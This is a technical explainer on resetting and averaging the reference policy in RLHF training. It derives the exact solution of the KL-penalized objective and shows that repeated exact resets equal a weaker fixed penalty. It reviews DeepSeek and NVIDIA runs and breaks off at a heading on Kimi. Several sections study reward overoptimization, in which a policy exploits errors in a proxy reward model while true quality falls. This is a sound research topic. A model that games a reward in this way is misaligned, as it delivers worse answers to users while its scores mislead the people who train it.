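# Resetting, Updating and Averaging the Reference Policy in RLHF

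## The fixed reference policy and the trade between reward and drift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's preferences between its answers. It became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one stage in turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a pretrained model on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. In the last step, reinforcement learning (RL), the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

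The RL literature calls the model being trained the "policy". A policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The initial policy $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start of RL, usually the SFT model. The reward model $r(x,y)$ is normally based on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Fitting the reward model means choosing the weights that maximize the probability of the recorded human choices under this rule.

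### The penalized objective and its exact solution

An optimizer with nothing but the score to go on can wreck the text. Lambert mentions models that repeat themselves, switch languages or produce strings of special characters. Most RLHF systems therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, also known as the anchor:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

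Here $\beta$ is the penalty strength, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the current policy and the reference give identical probabilities. Training code estimates it by sampling a response from the current policy, adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each model, and taking the difference. With $\beta = 0.05$, a response that is $e^{20}$ times as likely under the current policy as under the reference loses one point of reward. Because the samples come from the current policy, the penalty is severe where the policy puts probability on text that was very unlikely under the reference, and mild where the policy only stops producing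 something.

In the standard setup, the anchor is a frozen copy of the initial policy $\pi_0$. Drift is the KL divergence of the current policy from $\pi_0$, so the penalty in this setup is $\beta$ times the drift. Once a method moves the anchor, the penalty depends on the distance to the new anchor, while drift is still measured from $\pi_0$.

The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization of $J$ into the minimization of $\mathbb{E}[\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta]$. Now define $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. For each prompt the expression equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$, where

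$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

The formula multiplies the probability that the reference gives to a response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. The penalty strength $\beta$ sets how much a point of reward changes these probabilities. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and one scores a point higher, that one becomes about 7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero however high its reward. When the reference is $\pi_0$, the resulting policy is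 an exponential tilt of the initial policy, and the size of the tilt is $1/\beta$.

Lowering $\beta$ moves $\pi^*$ along a curve, away from $\pi_0$ and towards a policy that emits only the highest-scoring responses. No policy lies above this curve, because a policy with the same drift as $\pi^*$ but a higher expected reward would have a higher $J$, and $\pi^*$ maximizes $J$. The curve therefore gives the highest expected training reward at each level of drift, which makes it the reward–drift frontier. With exact optimization, changing the reference policy cannot improve on a well-chosen fixed $\beta$ on this frontier. Any advantage must come from real optimizers missing the optimum, or appear in a measure of quality other than the reward being optimized.

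### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

Such a measure matters because the reward model's output is only a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want. The model was trained on a finite set of comparisons, usually between responses of the initial policy, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves on to other kinds of text. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy scores better on new prompts too, but the scores are wrong. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) give a typical example in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, an overoptimized policy names the right one and then writes repeatedly that it is a major hub for a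 variety of airlines.

Measuring the effect requires judging the true quality of responses at many points in many training runs, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score, the gold reward, they treated as true quality. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored its responses with the gold model during training. The gold scores were not used to train the policy, so any gap between the proxy and gold scores directly measures how far optimizing against the proxy has led the policy away from the gold reward.

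Gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$, the square root of drift, Gao and colleagues could fit the RL runs by

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The fitted curve is back at its starting level at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the drift of the peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$ and nearly the same $a$, so their peaks came later and higher. The formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

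The hump also appears outside OpenAI's closed models. Coste and colleagues found it with an openly available 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, including when they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward.

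### What the KL penalty did to the two frontiers

Gao and colleagues ran nearly all of their RL experiments without a penalty ($\beta = 0$). In one set they varied the penalty, holding the policy and the proxy model at 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given drift, as the exact solution predicts, but they found no measurable improvement in gold reward at the same drift. A stronger penalty made the gold score settle earlier, and they compare its effect to early stopping. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, they left it out of their other experiments.

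Gao and colleagues caution that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". It also comes from one task environment and one RL algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), mostly at default settings. PPO implicitly penalizes distance from a recent version of the policy. They note that this indirectly slows drift from $\pi_0$ and seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, though they could not explain why. This is suggestive for work on moving anchors, because the recent policy acts as one, but they made the observation in passing and ran no experiment to isolate the effect.

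In later writing, Lambert states that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though it may require more training steps. He gives no measurements for this claim, and those of Gao and colleagues are evidence against it. Coste and colleagues report a result that fits the early-stopping picture. With a single reward model and noisy labels, a penalty of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but significantly reduced the final gold reward, much as stopping a run well before the peak would.

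If the 2022 finding holds in general, every fixed $\beta$ leads along the same gold frontier, and the choice of $\beta$ only determines where on it training stops. To improve on a fixed $\beta$, a rival method would then only need to reach a higher gold reward at the same drift from the reference policy.

### Two complaints against a fixed anchor

A common complaint about a fixed reference, made for instance in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), is that after a few hundred training steps the accumulated KL from it outweighs the reward in the loss and suppresses the useful part of the gradient. In experiments by Gao and colleagues without a KL penalty, drift rose roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while the reward levelled off. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports similar trouble in long training runs on reasoning problems. Some runs stopped improving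 while their KL from the reference spiked, and another, extended with unchanged settings, had a sharp drop in its validation score on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems. The remedy was to refresh the reference and the optimizer's internal state together, so the recovery cannot be credited to the reference alone.

A large penalty is not a fault in itself, though. At the optimum of $J$, a further gain in reward raises the penalty by the same amount, so a run that stalls there has reached the optimum set by $\beta$. The natural reply to someone who wants to go further is to use a smaller $\beta$. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) make this objection explicitly in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The stall is a reason to change the reference policy during training only if doing so achieves something that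 a smaller $\beta$ cannot.

The other complaint is that a fixed reference policy holds the model near a starting point that may be poor. Ackermann and colleagues write that the KL penalty "limits how much the policy can learn". Suppose a good response is $e^{50}$ times less likely under $\pi_0$ than the usual mediocre one. Under the closed-form solution, its reward must be $50\beta$ higher for the two to be equally likely. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarization experiments, the starting point was a 1-billion-parameter model fresh from supervised fine-tuning, which beat the dataset's reference summary in only 17.8% of comparisons, as judged by a gold reward model. Some recent large training efforts drop the penalty altogether.

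Defenders of the fixed anchor can answer that it belongs at $\pi_0$ because the reward model is reliable there, and that the quality of $\pi_0$ matters little. The reward model was trained on responses from the initial policy, or from something close to it. Moving the anchor away with the policy loses this protection unless something else, such as fresh labels, keeps the reward model accurate. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a newly trained reward model in each, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold reward, assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay constant and that the distances add up. But that gain comes from retraining the reward model, so there is no reason to expect it from a method that moves only the anchor.

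### Where to intervene, and how to judge the result

A training procedure can change the reference, either by copying the current policy into it or by replacing it with a moving average of the policy. It can also reset the policy to an earlier or averaged model, or average the parameters of several policies and continue training from the result. There is reason to suspect that copying has the same effect as weakening a fixed penalty. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards and exact optimization, each refresh of the reference adds $1/\beta$ to the log-odds of success. A weaker fixed penalty would also produce this increase.

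A higher final score therefore doesn't show that a method reduces overoptimization, because a weaker penalty can also produce one. The comparison needs a plot of gold reward against drift that includes both the new method and fixed-anchor runs at many values of $\beta$. Ackermann and colleagues draw such a plot for reference resets. However, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much optimization different algorithms have done. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, uses only about 6 nats of KL (the unit for natural logarithms) at $n = 1000$, while RL uses far more for a similar effect. Part of a policy's drift can also be change that affects neither reward. A method might thus gain at equal drift only because less of its drift is of this kind. A second plot, of gold reward against proxy reward, helps distinguish that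 from a policy that exploits the proxy's errors less. In either case, a method must at least give more gold reward at equal drift than a fixed anchor with a retuned $\beta$ to count as helping against overoptimization.

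## What repeated resets do when each round is solved exactly

A reference reset copies the current policy into the reference. The penalty strength $\beta$ stays the same, but the KL penalty drops to zero and afterwards measures distance from the copied policy. Real training rarely reaches the exact maximizer of $J$ between resets, but the case where every round does is much easier to analyse and serves as a baseline for real runs.

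### From k rounds to one weaker penalty

Let $\pi_k$ be the policy at the end of round $k$. The first round uses $\pi_0$ as its reference, so the closed-form solution for a fixed anchor applies directly:

$$\pi_1(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_1(x)}.$$

The second round has the same solution with $\pi_1$ in the place of $\pi_0$. Substituting the first line into it gives

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_2(x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{2r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_1(x)\,Z_2(x)}.$$

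Each further round multiplies by another factor $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by another constant. If $\pi_{k-1}$ is proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{(k-1)r/\beta}$, then $\pi_k$ is proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{(k-1)r/\beta}\, e^{r/\beta}$, so by induction

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

A single run with a fixed reference and penalty $\beta'$ ends at a policy proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{r/\beta'}$. When $\beta' = \beta/k$, this is the same policy that $k$ rounds with penalty $\beta$ produce, so the effective penalty of $k$ rounds is $\beta/k$.

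Ackermann and colleagues give this derivation in an appendix. They number the initial policy 1, so strictly following their indices would put $k-1$ in the exponent. The formula is right if $k$ counts completed rounds of training. A run with five resets has six such rounds if the last round also reaches its optimum. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove the same result by induction and connect it to mirror descent, an older optimization method that penalizes each step for its distance from the current point.

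The same argument applies when the penalty changes between rounds. If the rounds use strengths $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_k$, the exponents add, so the effective penalty is $1/(1/\beta_1 + \dots + 1/\beta_k)$. One round at 0.5 followed by one at 0.25 gives the same result as a single run at about 0.17.

Each round also adds the same amount to the log-odds between any two responses, their difference in reward divided by $\beta$. With right-or-wrong rewards, a right response scores one more than a wrong one, so its log-odds against the wrong one increase by $1/\beta$ per refresh.

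Huang and colleagues also show that, in the notation used here, the expected reward after $k$ exactly solved rounds falls short of the highest possible by at most $\beta \log C / k$, where $C$ is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability that $\pi_0$ gives a top-scoring response. They prove a similar bound for rounds solved only approximately. The exact bound depends on $\beta$ and $k$ only through the ratio $\beta/k$, so it gives no reason to prefer resets to a weaker fixed penalty when both reach their exact optimum.

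However large $\beta$ is, the effective penalty approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. A developer who resets indefinitely has in effect chosen to train without a penalty. The number of rounds now controls the strength of the penalty, as $\beta$ did under a fixed anchor.

### Three responses, one of them overrated

Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only three possible responses: a dull one, a good one, and a bad one that the reward model overrates. The initial policy produces them with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −2, and $\beta = 1$.

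Each round multiplies the weight of the good response, relative to the dull one, by $e \approx 2.72$ and that of the overrated response by $e^2 \approx 7.39$. After one round the weights are 0.70, 0.788 and 0.074. Dividing by their sum, 1.562, gives probabilities of 0.448, 0.505 and 0.047. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the drift, measured as the KL divergence of a tilted policy from its starting point, equals the size of the tilt times the expected reward, minus the logarithm of the normalizing sum. Here the drift is $0.599 - \log 1.562 = 0.153$. The same calculation for further rounds gives the table below.

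| Rounds | Fixed $\beta$ with the same optimum | Dull | Good | Overrated | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Drift | KL to latest reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (initial policy) | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0.448 | 0.505 | 0.047 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.207 | 0.632 | 0.161 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.066 | 0.552 | 0.382 | 1.32 | −0.21 | 1.59 | 0.18 |

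Proxy reward rises in every round, while gold reward peaks after the first and is below its starting value after the third, a small example of overoptimization. Resets neither cause nor prevent this, since a fixed reference with $\beta = 1/2$ or $1/3$ leads to exactly the same policies.

Resets also restrict which policies a run can end on. Gold reward along this path peaks at a tilt of about 1.25, where the reward is 0.42 and the drift is 0.25. A fixed penalty of 0.8 reaches this tilt, but no whole number of rounds at $\beta = 1$ does. Using more rounds with a stronger penalty, such as five rounds at $\beta = 4$, would come closer.

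Huang and colleagues prove that when each round is solved exactly, the probability of a top-scoring response never falls. This is desirable if the reward is correct, as their analysis assumes. But in the example, the top-scoring response is the bad one, and its probability rises from 1% to 38%.

### Drift and the KL to the latest reference

Training code usually logs the KL term that it subtracts from the reward. After a reset, this term measures the distance to the latest reference. In the example, it is 0.15, 0.18 and 0.18 at the ends of the three rounds, while drift from the original reference rises to 1.59. A fixed-reference run at $\beta = 1/3$ would end at the same policy but log the full 1.59. On a plot of reward against logged KL, the run with resets would therefore appear to reach the same reward with about one-ninth of the KL.

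Adding the readings up doesn't fix this, because they come to only 0.51. KL divergences along a path don't add like distances on a road. For exact rounds the missing part can be written down:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi_{k-1}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k-1} \,\|\, \pi_0) + \frac{k-1}{\beta}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{k-1}}[r]\right).$$

The last term is the proxy reward gained in the latest round, multiplied by the tilt the policy had already accumulated. It is 0.36 for the second round, twice that round's own reading, and 0.72 for the third, four times the reading. Real rounds are not solved exactly, so it is safer to keep a frozen copy of $\pi_0$ and score the policy's samples under it.

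The readings fall far short because drift grows roughly with the square of the number of equal small steps. After $k$ small steps in the same direction, the log-ratios between the policy and $\pi_0$ are about $k$ times as large as after one. The KL divergence averages these log-ratios over the policy's samples, which have also shifted about $k$ times as far towards responses with positive log-ratios. Without that shift, the positive and negative log-ratios would nearly cancel, so the average grows with the product of the two effects, $k^2$.

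In formulas, let $c$ be the size of the tilt. The expected proxy reward grows with $c$ at a rate equal to the variance of the proxy reward under the current policy, and drift grows at $c$ times that rate. If the variance stays near a constant $v$, then

$$\text{drift} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,c^2 = \frac{v\,k^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

The KL logged in a single round is about $v/(2\beta^2)$, so the sum over $k$ rounds is only $1/k$ of the policy's KL from the original reference. A developer could therefore make the logged KL as small as desired, without changing the final policy, by splitting the same total tilt across more rounds.

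In the example, the square law predicts that drift after two and three rounds is 4 and 9 times its value after one. The actual factors are 4.5 and 10.4, because the variance rises from 0.23 to 0.37 over the first two rounds. The law must eventually fail, since a policy that always gives the overrated response has a drift of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. By the end of a sixth round, drift would be 4.13, gold reward would be −1.80, and the KL to the latest reference would be 0.04. A fall in the KL to the latest reference can therefore mean that the policy has almost completely collapsed onto the overrated response.

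The same reasoning explains why drift grew roughly quadratically when Gao and colleagues ran RL without a penalty. They point out that each RL step modifies the policy left by the previous step, whereas best-of-$n$ sampling searches close to the initial policy and its KL grows only with about $\log n$. Quadratic growth requires the steps to push mostly in the same direction, because random steps in unrelated directions would partly cancel and drift would grow only in proportion to their number. For policies in which only the weights on top of frozen features are trained, Huang and colleagues prove a matching upper bound, showing that the KL divergence between two policies is at most a constant times the squared distance between their weights.

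### The limit on proxy reward, and its absence for gold reward

The exponential tilts make up the reward–drift frontier for proxy reward, and a short calculation shows how far below it any other policy lies. Let $\pi_c$ be the tilt of size $c$ and $\pi$ any policy with the same drift. Writing out the KL divergence between them gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_c) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - c\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] + \mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_c(x)].$$

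The same line with $\pi_c$ in the place of $\pi$ has zero on its left-hand side. Subtracting one from the other removes the normalizing term and the two equal drifts, and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_c)}{c} \ge 0.$$

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) reaches the same optimum by maximizing reward under a cap on KL divergence, which is a standard convex problem because expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and the KL divergence is convex. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) adds that the solution is unique and that any policy with near-optimal reward must be close to the tilt. For the penalized objective, *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives an analogous formula, in which any policy's shortfall equals $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the optimum.

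The proof holds no matter how $\pi$ was produced, so resets, moving-average references and weight averaging can at most bring imperfect training closer to the frontier. The frontier also becomes flatter as drift grows. At a tilt of size $c$, an extra nat of drift adds $1/c$ of proxy reward, or $\beta/k$ after $k$ rounds. In the example, that is one point per nat after the first round and $1/3$ of a point per nat after the third.

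RL probably falls well below the frontier, since it uses much more KL than best-of-$n$. A variant of best-of-$n$ that picks $n$ at random, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls Best-of-Poisson, needs at most 0.007 nats more KL than the tilt. The explicit penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments must have brought their runs closer to the frontier, yet it did not measurably improve gold reward at equal drift, so getting closer is evidently not enough to improve true quality.

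The tilt does not set an upper limit on gold reward at a given drift, as it does for proxy reward. In the three-response example, two rounds of resets produce a drift of 0.69, a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.31. Another policy with the same drift gives the good response 85% of the time and almost never gives the overrated one, so its proxy and gold rewards are both 0.85. This policy is the tilt that training on the gold reward itself would produce, and it has the highest gold reward possible at that drift. Giving up 0.1 of proxy reward could therefore raise gold reward by more than 0.5, but the proxy reward contains no information about which policy would achieve this.

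The optimal policy for a fixed anchor is unique, so any policy that beats it in gold reward at equal drift must have a lower proxy reward. Real fixed-anchor runs fall short of this optimum, so a new method may still beat them on both gold and proxy reward.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) traces gold reward along the ideal path without any RL. It draws 8,192 responses per prompt from the initial policy, reweights them by $e^{c r}$, and calculates the gold reward and KL of the reweighted pool. The best gold gain along the path grew with the square root of the logarithm of the comparison budget, as it did for best-of-$n$. Exact resets would follow the same path, so under this idealization, raising the gold peak requires a better reward model. The method only reaches moderate drift, because reweighting a pool of that size cannot produce more than $\log 8192 \approx 9$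 nats of KL.

### What would make resets more than a rescaling

The equivalence with $\beta/k$ depends on four assumptions: each round reaches its exact optimum, the model can represent any policy, the reward model stays the same, and the result of a round does not depend on the path training took. In practice, all four fail to some degree, but not every failure affects the result.

Take rounds that stop early. Suppose that round $i$ adds $r/\beta + e_i$ to the log-probabilities instead of $r/\beta$, where $e_i(x,y)$ is the error of that round. After $k$ rounds, up to a constant for each prompt,

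$$\log \pi_k = \log \pi_0 + \frac{k\,r}{\beta} + e_1 + \dots + e_k.$$

If every round goes only halfway to its exact solution, each error $e_i$ is $-r/(2\beta)$, and the result after $k$ rounds is still an exponential tilt, with an effective penalty of $2\beta/k$. Incomplete training alone can therefore only rescale the penalty. The policy leaves the path of exponential tilts only through errors that are not proportional to the reward, such as those that favour one of two responses with the same proxy reward. A tilt never changes the odds between two such responses, even if people would much prefer one of them.

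With a fixed anchor, the penalty discourages these errors for the rest of the run. A reset makes any existing errors part of the reference, so the penalty then discourages undoing them. This helps if the optimizer's habitual errors tend to improve the text and hurts if they tend to make it worse, but the algebra can't be used to determine which is the case.

The policy class matters for a similar reason. For models with frozen features, Huang and colleagues show that the exact tilt is available only if the reward is linear in those features, up to a constant for each prompt. In that case, every round shifts the weights by the same vector, and the equivalence holds exactly. For any other reward, even a perfect optimizer can only reach the nearest available policy. The next round starts from that approximation, so $k$ rounds need not end at the same policy as a single round with penalty $\beta/k$.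 A full language model is far more flexible, but it also cannot set the probability of each response independently of all others.

Retraining the reward model between rounds changes the final policy more directly. With reward models $r_1, \dots, r_k$, solving each round exactly gives a policy proportional to $\pi_0 \exp((r_1 + \dots + r_k)/\beta)$, which is the optimum for the average of the $k$ models with a fixed reference $\pi_0$ and penalty $\beta/k$. In theory, training on the averaged reward with a fixed reference would do equally well, so any gain in gold reward would come from the new labels.

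The remaining possible explanation for the benefit of resets is the training path. The exact optimum doesn't depend on the starting weights, the learning rate or the order of the prompts, but where a real optimizer ends up may depend on all of these. A run with $k$ rounds at $\beta$ makes a series of short moves under a strong penalty, while a single run at $\beta/k$ has a weak penalty from the first step. Ackermann and colleagues look for the benefit in these optimization dynamics, after an experiment in which both kinds of run reached roughly the same proxy reward but resets gave a clearly higher gold reward.

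## Copying the current policy into the reference during reinforcement learning

The best-documented uses of reference resets come from models trained by RL on mathematics and programming. A reset adds only a few lines to an ordinary training loop:

1. Copy the initial policy $\pi_0$ into the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
2. Train the policy to maximize reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$.
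3. When a chosen trigger occurs, copy the policy's weights into the reference.
4. Optionally, clear the optimizer's state.
5. Return to step 2.

Copying the current policy into the reference leaves the policy unchanged but reduces the penalty and its gradient to zero. The next update is therefore the same as it would be without a penalty.

### Choices within the procedure

The reference can be reset after a fixed number of steps or when training shows signs of trouble, such as a stalled reward or a falling validation score. A fixed interval is easier to reproduce. Waiting for signs of trouble avoids unnecessary resets but makes the effect of a reset harder to judge, because validation scores fluctuate and a better score tends to follow an unusually bad one even without a reset. Ackermann and colleagues use fixed intervals long enough for training to continue well past the point where the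 reward stalls. In their runs, the size of the gradient fell significantly only after that point.

Developers normally copy the latest policy into the reference. If validation scores have just collapsed, however, this would make the damaged policy the reference, and the penalty for moving away from it would make recovery harder. Developers can instead return to a checkpoint from before the collapse and use it as both policy and reference. This resets the policy as well as the reference, so the training since that checkpoint is lost.

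The penalty strength $\beta$ usually stays the same after each reset. Since $k$ exactly solved rounds have an effective penalty of $\beta/k$, a developer who doubles the number of rounds would have to double $\beta$ to reach the same optimum. Huang and colleagues prove guarantees for resets that rely on a strong penalty within each round, on the scale of the reward. Developers of large models have used values at least a thousand times smaller.

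Clearing the optimizer's state often accompanies the copy but is a separate intervention. Adam-family optimizers keep a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divide the first by the square root of the second. In steady training, noisy gradients partly cancel in the first average, which keeps steps small. Just after clearing, each average reflects only one gradient, so every weight moves by about the full learning rate. Clearing the state therefore enlarges the first few steps and removes accumulated momentum. Either effect could restart progress in a stalled run, even if the reference did not change.

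### DeepSeek's scheduled resets

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the RL algorithm behind most of the work in this section. For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses, scores them, and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The KL penalty enters the loss separately, as an estimate for each token:

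$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1.$$

An iterative version of GRPO copies the policy into the reference at the start of each round. At the end of each round, it retrains the reward model on fresh responses from the policy, mixed with 10% of older data. DeepSeek's researchers say they worked in rounds because the reward model becomes outdated. They tried two rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model and found a significant improvement on two mathematics benchmarks, most of it in the first round. Because they updated the reward model and the reference together, the experiment can't show what the copy contributed.

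DeepSeek kept the resets but dropped the learned reward when it later trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero by RL directly from a pretrained model, with no supervised fine-tuning. Instead of a learned reward, it used programs that checked the final answers to mathematics problems and ran test cases on code. Every 400 steps, the training code replaced the reference with the latest policy, and the KL coefficient was 0.001. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps. The resets were only one part of the training recipe, so this gain doesn't measure their separate effect. Performance jumped visibly at step 8,200, when the developers raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

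A rough calculation shows how much the resets weakened the penalty. The run had 26 intervals of 400 steps. Suppose the policy moved steadily in one direction, so that the penalty's pull grew in proportion to the number of steps since the last copy. The average pull would then correspond to 200 steps of movement. With $\pi_0$ as a fixed reference, it would correspond to 5,200 steps and be 26 times as strong. The effective penalty $\beta/k$ has the same factor, but here the rounds don't need to reach their optimum. A fixed reference with $\beta/26$ would have the same average pull, but the pull would be weaker at the beginning of the run and stronger at the end.

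### NVIDIA's prolonged training

Resets are a central part of NVIDIA's prolonged reinforcement learning method, ProRL (2025). According to Huang and colleagues, ProRL's developers reset the reference to keep the KL term from dominating the loss, a problem commonly attributed to fixed references. The follow-up, *Scaling Up RL*, gives the same explanation and a detailed training log.

The starting point was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. Training took about 16,000 GPU hours, or three weeks on the 32 GPUs used, with a KL coefficient of only 0.0001. The developers watched a validation set and reset the reference when scores fell badly or stopped improving, clearing the optimizer's state each time. They divide the process into eight runs:

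| Run | Change in the training setup | Reset mentioned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start with mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles | – | Scores rise, then become unstable |
| 2 | None | Yes | Scores improve again |
| 3 | Add instruction-following data | No | Responses begin to repeat and fail to stop |
| 4–5 | Penalize responses that fail to stop | No | Gains level off |
| 6–7 | Sample 32 responses per prompt instead of 16 | Two | Scores improve again |
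| 8 | Double the context to 16,000 tokens, return to 16 responses | No | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

The reset came without another change to the setup only between the first two runs. NVIDIA also extended Run 1 without a reset, which led to the sharp drop on Codeforces mentioned earlier. The two continuations are therefore close to a controlled comparison of the whole intervention, including the optimizer reset. NVIDIA would have needed a run that cleared only the optimizer's state to isolate the effect of the copy, and another that kept $\pi_0$ as the reference with a smaller $\beta$ to show that the reference had to change at all. Its ablations instead cover sampling temperature, clipping, prompt filtering, and ways to keep the policy's output varied.

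The final model beat the starting model by an average of 14.7% on mathematics (15.7% in the results section, but 14.7% in the summary), 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format, which the starting model consistently got wrong. The validation set used to decide when to reset also included parts of the benchmarks used in the final evaluation.

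The stated reason for the resets is harder to square with so small a coefficient. Leaving clipping aside, differentiating GRPO's loss gives each sampled token a weight of

$$A - \beta\left(1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}\right).$$

For a token that the policy has made more likely, the penalty's share of this weight is at most $\beta$, however far the policy has moved. With $\beta = 0.0001$ and advantages of around one, that share is negligible. It becomes large only for tokens that the policy has made far less likely. If the reference gives a token 10,000 times the policy's probability, the penalty's weight is about one, and the KL estimate for that token is nearly 10,000. The policy rarely samples such tokens, but a few of them would produce a sudden spike in the logged KL, and NVIDIA reports such spikes. Even a tiny penalty weight may add up over a long run, because the penalty always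 pulls toward the reference, while advantages within a group sum to zero and partly cancel. Comparing the sizes of the two gradients would settle how much the penalty matters, but NVIDIA did not measure them.

The same derivative shows that the equivalence with $\beta/k$ is only approximate. Its average over the policy's choices at a given position is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, whereas $J$ uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. The two divergences are nearly equal while the policy is close to the reference, so the equivalence should hold best when resets are frequent.

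### Kimi's squared loss

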